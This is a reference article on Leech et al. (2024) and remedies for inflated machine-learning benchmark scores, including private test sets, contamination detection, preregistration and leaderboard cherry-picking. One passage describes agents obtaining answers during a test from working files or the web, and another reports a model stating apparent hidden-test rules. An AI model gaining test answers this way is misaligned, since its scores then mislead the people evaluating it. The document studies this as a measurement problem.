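# Remedies for questionable evaluation practices in machine learning: the proposals of Leech et al. (2024)

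## The problem, the four remedies and the paper's reception

"Questionable practices in machine learning" is a 2024 paper by Leech, Vazquez, Kupper, Yagudin and Aitchison about how researchers make their models look better than they are without committing outright fraud. It recommends four remedies: test sets that model builders keep apart from training or never see, preregistration of experiments, standards for reporting results, and release of the code behind the scores. This account of the paper is based on descriptions by others.

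### How a benchmark score comes about

Machine learning researchers mostly compare models on benchmarks. A benchmark consists of a task, a dataset of inputs with their correct outputs, and a scoring rule, such as the share of questions a model gets right. Researchers with a new method usually report its score next to those of its baselines, the rival models or methods they compare it with. The best score so far on a benchmark is called the "state of the art".

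Researchers divide their data into three sets. The model learns from the training set. The researcher then uses the validation set to choose between versions of the model, such as versions with different hyperparameters (settings the researcher chooses, such as the speed of learning, rather than values learned in training). The test set should be used only at the end, to score the finished model. A test set is "held-out" if it has been kept apart from training and tuning. It is "private" if its keeper also never publishes it and personally runs every model on it.

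A third set is needed because luck tends to inflate the best score among many versions of a model. Suppose a researcher has twenty versions, each of which would get exactly 70% right on an endless supply of questions. On a test of 1,000 questions, their scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points (√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000)). If the versions make their errors independently, the best of the twenty will score about 72.7% on average, and the best of a hundred about 73.6%. Real versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, which reduces this inflation, but someone who sees only the best score still can't tell luck from improvement. Picking the winner on the validation set and then scoring it once on fresh questions removes the inflation, because those questions played no part in the choice.

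In *paper thoughts*, an October 2024 post about the Leech paper, Beckham makes the same point in terms of generalization error, a model's error on unseen data. The test score is an unbiased measure of that error only if nobody used it to select the model. A company may well want to retrain the chosen model afterwards on all its data, including the test set. Beckham sees nothing wrong with that, but the company should then report the test score from before the retraining.

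Language models give evaluators more choices to make. Evaluators have to decide on the wording and what counts as a correct answer in the evaluation harness, the code that prompts a model, runs it on the test items and scores its answers. They also have to set the elicitation budget, meaning the attempts, tokens, tools and prompting effort that the model gets.

### Motive and room

The person who makes these choices is often the person whose model is being ranked. Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022), in *The worst of both worlds*, point out that researchers get new methods into the leading conferences and journals by improving on benchmark numbers. Companies have a similar commercial motive. Reiter (2025), in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, thinks that vendors treat benchmarks as marketing, where they can bend the truth, and that academic culture puts little value on careful evaluation.

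Hullman and colleagues list many ways researchers can make their results look better. Researchers can choose the performance measure after seeing the results, or report the best run without saying how many models they trained to get it. They can filter the data in ways that make the problem easier. They can also tune their own method heavily while barely tuning the baseline, which may be the most damaging of these practices because the table of results looks normal. Hullman and colleagues cite work on generative adversarial networks, a family of image-generating models, where most of the claimed differences between methods disappeared with enough tuning.

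None of this requires dishonesty. Fleuret's *Proper evaluation protocols* gives the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which thousands of researchers have run millions of experiments. Even if each of them looked at the test score only once, the field as a whole has been tuning on the test set, because researchers read each other's papers and build on whatever scored well.

*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, presents competition on a shared test set as having driven progress despite a long tradition of complaints about it, though it also describes a current crisis in benchmarks. This defense is compatible with the complaints, because a shared test could steer a field toward better methods over many years even if many individual scores were too high. The four remedies are meant to fix those individual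 scores.

### From psychology to machine learning

A questionable research practice is a choice in doing or reporting research that makes results look better than they are but falls short of fraud. In *Bestiary of Questionable Research Practices in Psychology*, Nagy, Hergert and colleagues (2025) trace the term to a 1992 report by a panel of the US national academies. The panel wanted a name for conduct that broke with the traditional values of research but was not misconduct.

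It became famous through a 2012 survey by John and colleagues, who asked 2,155 American psychologists about ten such practices. Depending on the practice, between 1.7% and 66.5% admitted to it at least once, with higher rates for practices that seemed milder and easier to justify. These figures depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2016, Fiedler and Schwarz surveyed 1,138 German psychologists using clearer wording and also took into account how often people repeated each practice. They estimated prevalence at about a fifth of the American figure. So there may be a few practices that most psychologists have used at some point, but it doesn't follow that psychologists normally work this way.

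Nagy and colleagues agreed on a definition by consensus and catalogued 40 practices. Their definition covers ways of handling data that are likely to mislead, "typically in the interest of the researcher", and excludes fraud and random error. Definitions are still debated, and *Commentary on Nagy et al. (2025)* (2026) argues that a good one has to start from a clear ethical basis. In machine learning, the boundary between these practices and honest error matters most, because a researcher who accidentally lets test data into training gets the same inflated score as one who does it knowingly.

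*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) describes two of psychology's questionable practices that carry over fairly directly to machine learning. One is HARKing, "hypothesizing after the results are known". In psychology, this means finding a pattern and then writing the paper as if one had predicted it. In machine learning, it can mean trying many ideas on a benchmark and publishing the one that worked, or choosing the benchmark after seeing the results. The other is p-hacking, where a researcher keeps reanalyzing data until a result is statistically significant. The machine learning counterpart is searching through hyperparameters until the desired result turns up. Hullman and colleagues compare the two fields' goals, arguing that psychologists end up optimizing for significance and machine learning researchers for beating the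 state of the art.

The analogy has limits, because psychologists mostly want to explain behavior, often with small samples and noisy measurements, while machine learning researchers mostly want accurate predictions and may have a great deal of data. Lists of bad practices also transfer poorly between fields. Nagy and colleagues describe focus groups in which 105 researchers from five broad areas of scholarship identified 40 questionable practices, only one of which recurred in all five areas. That seems a good reason for machine learning to have its own list, and it's also a reason not to borrow psychology's percentages. Bell and Kampman proposed running the same kind of survey on researchers in the field, which would be the way to get percentages for machine learning.

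### Earlier critiques

Lipton and Steinhardt raised similar complaints before Leech and colleagues did. Their 2018 paper, *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, described four bad habits: passing off speculation as explanation, misidentifying the source of an improvement, using mathematics to impress, and using words loosely. Only the second concerns scores. Their main example is a study of language models by Melis and colleagues, which found that a series of published gains came from better hyperparameter tuning, not from the new architectures that the original researchers had credited. When all the models were tuned equally, the best performer was the LSTM, a network design that had barely changed since 1997.

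Lipton and Steinhardt took some of their bad examples from their own papers and said they weren't offering a balanced view. They granted that standards of reproducibility had improved a lot over the previous decade. They suggested some causes (a fast-growing field, too few experienced reviewers, rewards for short-term attention) but labeled these as guesses. Their remedy for each habit was, in their words, "don't do it". The 2024 paper goes further by recommending procedures that could work on people who have already heard that advice.

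Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, examined how widespread one fault, leakage, is. They define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the thing it predicts, caused by how the data was collected, sampled or prepared. Since the relationship doesn't hold in the world the researcher wants to draw conclusions about, it usually makes the model look better than it is. They gathered 22 earlier papers that documented errors in 17 fields, and found leakage in every field, affecting 294 papers in total.

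They sort leakage into eight types. Four come from a failure to separate training and test data:

- having no test set at all
- preparing the training and test data together
- using the test data to decide which features the model should use
- having copies of the same item on both sides

A fifth is a feature the model shouldn't have, as when a model "predicts" high blood pressure from the patient's use of drugs for it. In the remaining three, the test set doesn't suit the claim being tested: it contains data from before the training period although the model is supposed to forecast, it shares patients or other units with the training data, or it is an unrepresentative sample.

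Kapoor and Narayanan's own test case was the prediction of civil wars. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine learning models do far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage behind every such claim they reviewed. When they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression.

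This is much stronger evidence than a list of anecdotes, but the figure of 294 doesn't show what share of all work is affected, because Kapoor and Narayanan started from papers that reported errors. They call it a lower bound. They also studied science that uses machine learning as a tool, which they explicitly distinguish from research on machine learning methods, where most benchmark contests take place. Their explanation still applies to that research. In most of the science they looked at, the researcher has the whole dataset from the start, which is often how the leak happens, whereas in a prediction competition an impartial third party holds the test data and no entrant sees it before the end.

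### What each remedy is for

The following match of remedies to faults is this reference's own arrangement and not the paper's.

Held-out and private test sets address contamination, in which information about test answers reaches a model by any route other than the ability being tested. Contamination overlaps with leakage but is narrower, because leakage also includes unrepresentative test sets, which can mislead without revealing any answers. A held-out set works if everyone with access behaves well and makes no mistakes. A private set requires less trust in the model's builder but more in whoever keeps the set. Neither helps if the test has the wrong questions. Kapoor and Narayanan mention pneumonia detectors that learned from one hospital's X-rays and did not generalize to another's, a problem that keeping the first hospital's test images secret would not have fixed.

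Preregistration is a time-stamped record of the hypotheses and analysis plan, made before the results exist. It is meant to keep researchers from selecting what to report after seeing the results. If the record names the measure and the baselines, a reader can check whether the published comparison is the one the researcher planned. Bell and Kampman suggest that the record could also state the range of hyperparameters to search, or at least the search method. They concede that model development is largely exploratory and so hard to plan. Machine learning conferences have so far tried preregistration mainly in workshops.

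Reporting standards are meant to address missing information. As Hullman and colleagues put it, a score reported without the number of models trained, the computing budget and the variation between runs is a best case, not what one should expect. Some conferences already use checklists to request this information.

Releasing evaluation code is meant to address results that nobody else can check. Kapoor and Narayanan give a reason to think this matters. Most of the reviews they drew on looked only at the text of papers, so they would have missed any error visible only in the code. But rerunning someone's code confirms only that it produces the reported number. Bell and Kampman distinguish this from confirming the conclusion, which takes an independent test of the idea.

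The remedies match the problems only loosely in places. Someone who tunes a model on the test set is both contaminating it and selecting after the fact. A private test set with a limit on submissions would largely stop them. Preregistration, full reporting and open code would at most make the tuning easier to catch, and only if someone checks. Nagy says much the same of psychology's reforms in the Association for Psychological Science's *International Team Constructs Definition, Inventory of Questionable Research Practices*, where open science practices are said to usually not prevent questionable practices but often make them easier to detect. Hullman and colleagues say of psychology that no amount of openness or preregistration will make a study replicate if its measurements are mostly noise, and this limit applies to all four remedies.

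### Reception

Beckham's post is the only substantial documented response to the paper. Beckham enjoyed the paper and would like to have written it. Most of the post is about one practice the paper lists, which is to keep tuning after looking at the test set.

Beckham attributes the problem partly to researchers not knowing the difference between validation and test sets, and partly to peer review. Reviewers want novelty and a results table in which the new method scores highest. Researchers who follow the rules can't guarantee that result, because they aren't allowed to optimize the test score. They can, however, keep selecting models on validation scores until one beats every baseline. So people treat the two sets as one instead of reporting them separately. Beckham sympathizes, and admits that it is nerve-racking to have one's career depend on a number one isn't allowed to optimize.

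Beckham's post is an insider's explanation and offers no data on how common this is, but it fits what others report. Lipton recalls that early in graduate school a postdoc told him a paper needed more equations, which was advice about reviewers rather than the science. If Beckham is right, a researcher who adopts the remedies alone gives up an advantage that competitors keep. Urging individual researchers to adopt them probably wouldn't change that, but conferences and journals could, by requiring the remedies of everyone or by accepting good work whose numbers aren't the highest.

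The post is unfinished, with a placeholder for a planned section on overclaiming and underclaiming, and it doesn't assess the four remedies. The lack of other documented reviews isn't evidence about how widely people have read the paper or acted on it. Vazquez and Leech, who co-wrote the paper, have since returned to contamination. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) studies semantic duplicates, which are training examples that express the same content as a test item in different words or code.

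## Keeping test answers away from the model

### Running a private test set

The simplest way to keep test answers out of a model is not to publish them. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) propose that benchmark builders withhold part of each benchmark, regularly compare models' scores on the public and private parts, and retire the benchmark once the gap is statistically significant. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI series of abstract puzzles, does something similar, but it also limits the scores it gives out and keeps a second secret set in reserve.

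The builder should randomly split the items into public and private sets before release. If someone writes the private items later or picks them by hand, they may be harder or easier than the public ones, which makes a gap between the two scores difficult to interpret. Under its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, the ARC Prize Foundation checks that the public and secret scores of outside submissions roughly agree. It allows a difference of 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1 because the public tasks are easier than the secret ones. It allows only 3 points on ARC-AGI-2, where it matched difficulty more closely, but 15 on ARC-AGI-3, where the public tasks are harder.

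The private part also has to be fairly large. For a model that scores around 70%, each part needs about 670 questions for a five-point gap between them to equal two standard errors. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that ARC-AGI-2 has two secret sets of 120 tasks each. A score of 50% on 120 tasks has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so an honest submission could easily miss the 3-point limit by chance.

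A higher score on the public part than on the secret part suggests that the public items have leaked. The foundation watches for a shrinking gap, which may mean that the secret items are leaking too.

### How scores leak a secret set

Whoever keeps a test set secret still has to tell entrants their scores, and every score reveals a little about the answers. Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions, and an entrant who has never seen them submits random answers. The score will typically be about four points above or below 50. If it's above 50, the entrant keeps the answers, and if it's below, they flip every one, which leaves them with a list that is about 54% right. After 100 such submissions, they can take a majority vote across the lists on each question and get about 79% right.

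Random guessing wouldn't work on ARC-AGI, because each answer is a whole grid of colored cells. Answers are more likely to leak through the gradual tuning that Fleuret describes for MNIST, in which teams build on whatever scores well. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, report that by 2024 the ARC Prize organizers had given out roughly 10,000 scores on the same 100 secret tasks and had acknowledged the risk of overfitting. The best score on the secret set rose from 33% to 55.5% that year. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, credit the rise to new techniques. The scores alone can't show how much of it was overfitting, but scores on fresh tasks of the same difficulty could have.

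The usual defense is to divide the secret part of the test set again. Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, uses one portion for live scores and another for the final ranking, and entrants don't see their scores on the second portion until the end. ARC-AGI-2 does the same, with a "semi-private" set for live scores and a private set for awarding prizes. Entrants in the 2025 competition made 15,154 submissions, so without the second set the problem would have been at least as bad as before.

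Another weakness of the semi-private set is that the foundation has to send the tasks to a company's servers to test its commercial model. The foundation requires the company to agree not to retain them, but admits that some leakage is possible over time. It also tells companies not to use its tests as a development tool.

The keeper eventually has to retire the test set. Haimes and colleagues would wait for a significant gap, whereas the foundation releases a new version roughly every year. Replacing the set on a schedule seems safer for small test sets because it doesn't depend on anyone detecting the leak. Both approaches require someone to keep writing new items, and Haimes and colleagues concede that their scheme would substantially burden benchmark builders.

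### Benchmarks that are already public

Once a benchmark is public, it's too late to withhold anything. For such benchmarks, Haimes and colleagues proposed the retro-holdout in 2024, a set of new questions written afterwards to be indistinguishable from the old ones. If the two sets are alike and a model does worse on the new one, the difference should come from exposure to the old one. They tried this on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods, and wrote the new questions without using language models.

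They then ran four tests of whether the two sets were distinguishable:

- Three older models, whose training data ended before TruthfulQA came out, should find both sets equally hard. Their scores on the two sets differed by 1.3, 1.2 and 3.3 points.
- BERT, a small language model that they trained to tell the sets apart, was right 53.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.
- They turned each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and checked whether the average similarity within each set was what random reshuffling of the questions would produce.
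- People who saw two old questions and one new one picked out the new one 31.3% of the time, where guessing would give 33.3%.

The new set passed because none of the tests found a difference at the 5% significance level. Small samples can hide real differences, so this doesn't prove that the sets are the same. For one of the older models, the difficulty gap was uncertain by 8 points in either direction.

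Haimes and colleagues then compared twenty models on the two sets and found that scores on the original were inflated by up to 16 points. GPT-4 scored 11.1 points higher on the original than on the new questions, and GPT-3.5 scored 13.1 points higher. The researchers concluded that developers will game evaluations if nobody oversees them, but a gap like this shows that a model was exposed to the test, not whether anyone intended it.

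These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Some of the new questions were on the web by January 2024, so the comparison is reliable only for models whose training data ended before then. It also covers only one category of TruthfulQA, and only the questions that the benchmark's builders had not filtered with a version of GPT-3 that is no longer available. Few people have time to repeat this work for every benchmark, but skipping the checks is risky. Another team wrote GSM1k, a remake of the school math benchmark GSM8K, and reported that some models did up to 13% worse on it. Haimes and colleagues found that they could tell GSM1k from the original, so differences between the questions may explain part of that drop.

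A newer method checks a model's output for the old questions. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, applied it in November 2026 to four public base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. A base model naturally continues with more questions in the same format, but sometimes these were other questions from the test set, with their answers.

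Qin and colleagues count an item as leaked only if the model, without being given the item in the prompt, writes out the full question, all its options and the reference answer together. They ignore differences in capitals and spacing but don't accept paraphrases. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, along with the reference solutions. In one problem it copied the original typo "examble".

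To work out what a score owes to such items, they calculate an "Anti-Hack" score, which marks every leaked item as wrong and leaves the total number of items unchanged. ERNIE had solved all 164 HumanEval problems. Marking the 158 leaked ones as wrong leaves 6 out of 164, or 3.66%. Qin and colleagues did the same for 20 benchmarks and averaged the results:

| Base model | Original average | Anti-Hack average | Points lost |
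|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. This is very good evidence that its training data included test items, and so that its lead can't be trusted, but it doesn't show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four. The Anti-Hack score counts every leaked item as one the model would have failed without the leak, which is surely too harsh. ERNIE's score on GSM8K falls from 91.21 to 17.21 because 80.1% of the questions leaked, but it still got about 86% of the remaining questions right, compared with about 92% of the leaked ones. Its real ability at school math is probably much closer to 86% than to 17%, unless many of the remaining questions had leaked too.

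The method can't show that a model hasn't seen an item, because the model may have learned it without reciting it during the test. The method can also raise false alarms. WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model that sees one sentence can often write the other. The method flagged between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande as leaked for all four models, but Qin and colleagues don't treat those matches as evidence of leakage.

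They also looked at Terminal-Bench 4.0, which gives AI agents computer tasks and grades the results with hidden tests. Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated what appeared to be rules from the hidden tests while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for an earlier model, Kimi-K3. An automatic judge counted these cases, so they are only candidate leaks. Still, hiding a test from an agent while it works does little good if the test is already in its training data.

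### What a private set leaves open

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that holding out a private test set closes only one of five routes by which answers can reach a model:

- Direct contamination means that the test items themselves get into the training data, whether word for word, in translation or partly paraphrased. A private set prevents this for as long as it stays private.
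- Derivative contamination means that the model has read the material behind the questions. A secret genomics test may draw on published case reports, for example, and those are already on the web. The builder would have to control where the material comes from, or write questions that require combining several sources.
- Temporal contamination means that the model's training data includes the outcome it is supposed to predict. If a question asks which gene causes a disease, based on the evidence before the discovery, the model may simply remember the discovery. The builder can avoid this by asking about things that nobody knew when the training data ended.
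- Distributional contamination means that the questions are new but follow such a familiar pattern that the model can skip the intended reasoning. Evaluators can check for this by changing names, numbers and irrelevant details, and reporting the scores on both versions.
- Acquired contamination means that the model finds the answers during the test, for instance in its working files or on the web. Isolating the model and reading the record of what it did both help. The benchmark's builder can't rule this out in advance, because it depends on the particular run.

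"One of five" is a count of categories and doesn't measure how many points each route adds. Angulo and colleagues defined the categories by which remedies fail against them, so the result partly follows from the definitions. Direct contamination could well be the biggest problem for many benchmarks, as it seems to be for ERNIE on HumanEval. A private set also gives some protection against acquired answers, since an agent can't look up answers that aren't online. But the list is useful for anyone who thinks a private test set is necessarily clean, and none of the 41 documents that Angulo and colleagues audited addressed all five routes.

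ARC-AGI may be an example of the distributional route. The puzzles reach a model as grids of numbers, and the foundation's prompt mentions neither ARC nor colors. Yet Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's color code in its reasoning, referring to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. In their 2026 report, Chollet and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data. They believe that models now do better on the secret tasks because those are so similar to the public ones, but they can't say by how much, or whether it was deliberate. The color code shows that the model had learned the format, but it doesn't show that this raised its score.

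Leech and Vazquez's later work with Spiesberger and colleagues on semantic duplicates provides better evidence. They searched the published training data of Olmo 3, a language model. The search covered a 1% sample of the data from pretraining, the first and largest stage, and all the data from the later stages. For each test item, they used embeddings to find the most similar training examples, then had a language model judge whether these posed the same task.

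Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the tested problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The small pretraining sample and the matches that the judge missed would both lead to undercounting duplicates. The MBPP result is less surprising given how ordinary the exercises can be. One asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which programmers write all the time. Code like that would have been in the training data even if MBPP had been secret from the start, so secrecy doesn't solve the problem.

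The usual methods of filtering training data, which mostly look for shared strings of text, don't solve the problem either. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues had found. All the filters together removed 10.9% of those duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

To test the effect of these duplicates at a realistic rate, the researchers first estimated how common they are. Among the 0.1% of training examples most similar to an MBPP item, about 40% were real duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 examples. The researchers then wrote four duplicates of each question in one half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories, and mixed these into 10,000 training examples. They fine-tuned three models on the mixture and tested them on the other half of MuSR. The models scored 10 to 11 points higher than the same models trained on clean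 data.

The amount of duplication is realistic for each question but perhaps not overall. Olmo's data contained no natural duplicates of MuSR, so the duplication rate comes from a different benchmark, and duplicating 125 questions at once made 5% of the training data resemble MuSR. For Olmo, part of the difference came from the clean model getting worse during training. But the effect appeared in all three models, so it's probably real, though its size in commercial models is unknown.

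Comparing public and private scores can therefore miss contamination. In a separate experiment with heavier contamination, training on duplicates of half of MuSR raised Olmo's accuracy from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves. If the first half had been public and the second private, whoever held the private half would have seen two similar scores and no sign of contamination.

A model that improves on questions it has never seen may have learned something, but Spiesberger and colleagues argue that the learning is shallow because it mostly doesn't carry over to similar benchmarks. Their evidence for this is weaker. The comparison benchmark for MuSR was a set of detective stories on which Olmo scored 28%, when guessing would give about 24%. A model that can barely do a test may not improve on it even if its reasoning has improved. For a benchmark of logic puzzles, the comparison was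 a set of science questions, which isn't very similar. And for MBPP, the duplicates raised the score on the comparison benchmark, HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks like learning that does carry over. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison benchmarks are imperfect, and recommend choosing ones on which the model already scores well above chance. They also recommend benchmarks that builders continually refresh.

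### NIST's blind tests

Cioppa and colleagues suggest that an independent party, such as a regulator, a competition organizer or a scientific consortium, should keep the private test set. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology took on this role in July 2026 with its AI Technology Evaluation program. NIST (2026) describes the program as a neutral third party that tests models on unpublished data. Outside organizations supply datasets that others can't access, and developers volunteer their models for testing. NIST publishes the results of every model submitted, so developers can't withhold bad scores.

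Using original data could help with both direct and derivative contamination, provided the data doesn't come from published material. But the supplier presumably still has a copy, so NIST would have to be careful about testing that supplier's own models.

The program is too new to have shown that it works. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, all of which use images: reading measurements from quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor devices that trap electrons (641 trials), checking variants in the human genome (10,000 trials), and spotting public safety emergencies in video frames (3,000 trials). NIST's *AITE Test Results* has scores for only one system, "Example Model 1". Its average error rate on the genome test was 0.56. If that rate is a plain average of false alarms and misses, it is worse than the 0.5 expected from tossing a coin. NIST plans to expand to hundreds of tests, but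 in the first phase it will accept very few new tests or models. For now, NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar performance on other data or tasks.

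## Fixing the analysis before seeing the results

### Picking the winner afterwards

NIST's rule of publishing every result deals with selective reporting, where a developer tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score. Secrecy can't solve this problem. Luck inflates the best score more when the test is smaller. If the twenty equally good versions in the earlier example took a test of 400 questions instead of 1,000, the standard error would rise to about 2.3 points, and the best score would be about 4.3 points too high on average instead of 2.7.

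Picking the best of several results distorts comparisons between methods even more. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings of a new method but runs an equally good baseline only once. Each of the 21 runs is equally likely to score highest, so the new method wins about 20 times out of 21. If the baseline also gets 20 settings, each method is equally likely to win.

Something like this happened on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased model variants there and published only the score of the one they chose. Between January and March 2025, Google tested 10 variants. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4, or 43 counting those on the Arena's separate image leaderboard.

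It's less clear how much the companies gained. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain but reported it as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulated spread between variants was arbitrary. That seems right, and the gain is proportional to the spread. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

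Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the operator. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena objects that the difference is just noise because the error margins overlap, but a company that picks its highest score exploits this noise. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would score roughly 20 points too high.

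Arena's better answer is that it keeps collecting votes after a model's release, so luck gradually matters less. It also thinks it's good to help companies find their best variant. That may be true, though the variant Arena's visitors like most isn't necessarily the best for other purposes. In an earlier reply, Arena said that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. This disappointed the programmer Willison, who thought it failed to address the cherry-picking, which rewards gaming and hides how well a company's other models did.

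Both sides have a stake in this. Several of the critics work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. The critics say only a few favored companies could test many variants. Arena says anyone could, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. Singh and colleagues want every score published and a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time. If a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, Arena planned to mark its model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. That would remove much of the luck, but readers still wouldn't know how the other variants had scored.

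### What to register

Leaderboard operators can require companies to disclose every score, but researchers who run their own tests have to commit themselves to an analysis before they see the results. They can do this by filing a plan on a site such as AsPredicted or the Open Science Framework, which records the date. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) provides draft forms for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language.

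Suppose a team thinks that a language model gets better at math if the prompt tells it to check its work. Its plan could cover the following, most of which is in those forms:

- The question is whether checking raises accuracy, and how large a rise would count as an improvement.
- The metric is the share of final answers that match the reference answers, according to a named piece of software.
- The data entry gives the benchmark's version and how the team will split it. It also describes how well the team already knows the data.
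- The baseline is the same model without the instruction to check. Both methods get the same tuning budget, say 20 prompts tried on the validation set.
- The prompts are there word for word, along with settings such as the token limit and the temperature, which controls how random the output is.
- The exclusion rule covers answers that the software can't read. The team might rerun each one once and then mark it wrong.
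- The statistical test comes with the threshold that the team will use to draw its conclusion.
- The stopping rule fixes the number of questions and repeat runs, so that the team can't keep adding runs until it likes the result.

The team may still depart from the plan if it reports what it changed and why. It can also keep the plan private until it publishes, which should reduce the fear that a competitor will steal the idea.

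### One form before training and one before testing

A plan like this works better for studying prompts than for developing a new model, because developers rarely know in advance what their final model will look like. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) therefore splits the plan into two forms.

Researchers fill in the first form before any training or validation. In it they state the research question, the outcome to predict, the inputs, the training and test data, any filtering, the metrics and the baselines. They can look at the data beforehand, for instance to find missing values, but not at how the inputs relate to the outcome. After that they can train and tune as much as they like. Just before testing, they fill in the second form with the final method, its settings, the random seeds and the computing budget. They also state whether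 they have already accessed the test data and what has changed since the first form.

The first form matters because a researcher can choose a problem that makes a model look good without touching the test set. Hofman and colleagues give the example of predicting how far a post will spread on social media. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least 10 re-posts can be nearly 100% accurate because so few posts do, but a model that predicts the number of re-posts explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both during validation might publish only the first, with a properly measured test score.

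Hofman and colleagues tried the forms on six PhD students, who each had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey data. The first form was harder to fill in than the second. Several students listed options they might try instead of committing to one, and the researchers had to remind them to choose. One student registered a plan to fill in missing values with the mean and kept to it, even after deciding that the most common value would be better.

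The researchers then asked the students what they would do if the test score was lower than expected. Three said they would stick to the plan. The other three said they would go back to the test data, for example to try different hyperparameters, which would bias the score unless they reported it. Two of those three also thought they should be able to keep updating the registration. Five of the six students saw benefits in preregistering, so the misunderstanding wasn't due to general hostility to the practice.

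This is useful evidence about where people get stuck, but it doesn't show whether the forms make published scores more accurate. The study had no comparison group, and the students couldn't have looked at the test data early because the researchers withheld it until the end. Hofman and colleagues also warn that researchers who choose to preregister may be the ones who were careful anyway.

### Accepting papers before the experiments

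Preregistration by itself doesn't change what reviewers reward. If Beckham is right that reviewers want the new method to have the highest number in the table, one solution is to have them decide whether to accept a paper before there are any results. Other fields call this a registered report. Reviewers judge the question and the planned experiments, and the authors run the experiments only after acceptance.

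NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, hosted workshops on pre-registration in 2020 and 2021. The organizers of the 2020 workshop argue in NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment* that the race to beat the state of the art leaves negative results unpublished, so other groups waste time repeating them. The workshop's final proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contain 23 papers. According to NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop*, the organizers considered the pilot a success and received requests to repeat it.

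*Pre-registration in a nutshell* (Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, 2021) lists ten accepted proposals for the 2021 workshop. Authors could submit their results the following spring for a second review of whether they had made a good-faith attempt at the planned experiments. This workshop also led to a volume of proceedings, with a *Preface* (2022) by the organizers.

So machine learning researchers can work this way, at least in a workshop they volunteered for. The number of papers doesn't show whether their results were more reliable than those of ordinary papers. The format also doesn't seem to have spread much. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux wrote in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) that such workshops had apparently not yet changed practice.

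### Registering for the next model

In psychology, preregistration works best when the researcher registers before collecting any data. Van Miltenburg and colleagues thought it would usually be fine to register an NLP study on a public dataset, provided the system's outputs and scores didn't exist yet. But anyone can query a released language model, so a researcher could try fifty prompts, register the best one and then run the experiment as if it were new. The registration date would be genuine, but it would be very little evidence that the researcher chose the prompt before seeing results.

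Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to a model that doesn't exist yet. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, registers it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and runs it on the first eligible model released. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply to any new release; for example, it might name the model families and set limits on price or benchmark scores. The plan should also say how many unreadable answers would disqualify a model, and what happens if a company launches a new family.

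Thomas and colleagues worried that researchers who use language models to label data can adjust the prompt until the labels support their hypothesis. They tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. Thomas and colleagues took the true share to be zero because the reviews predate public chatbots. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about 50% of the pairs.

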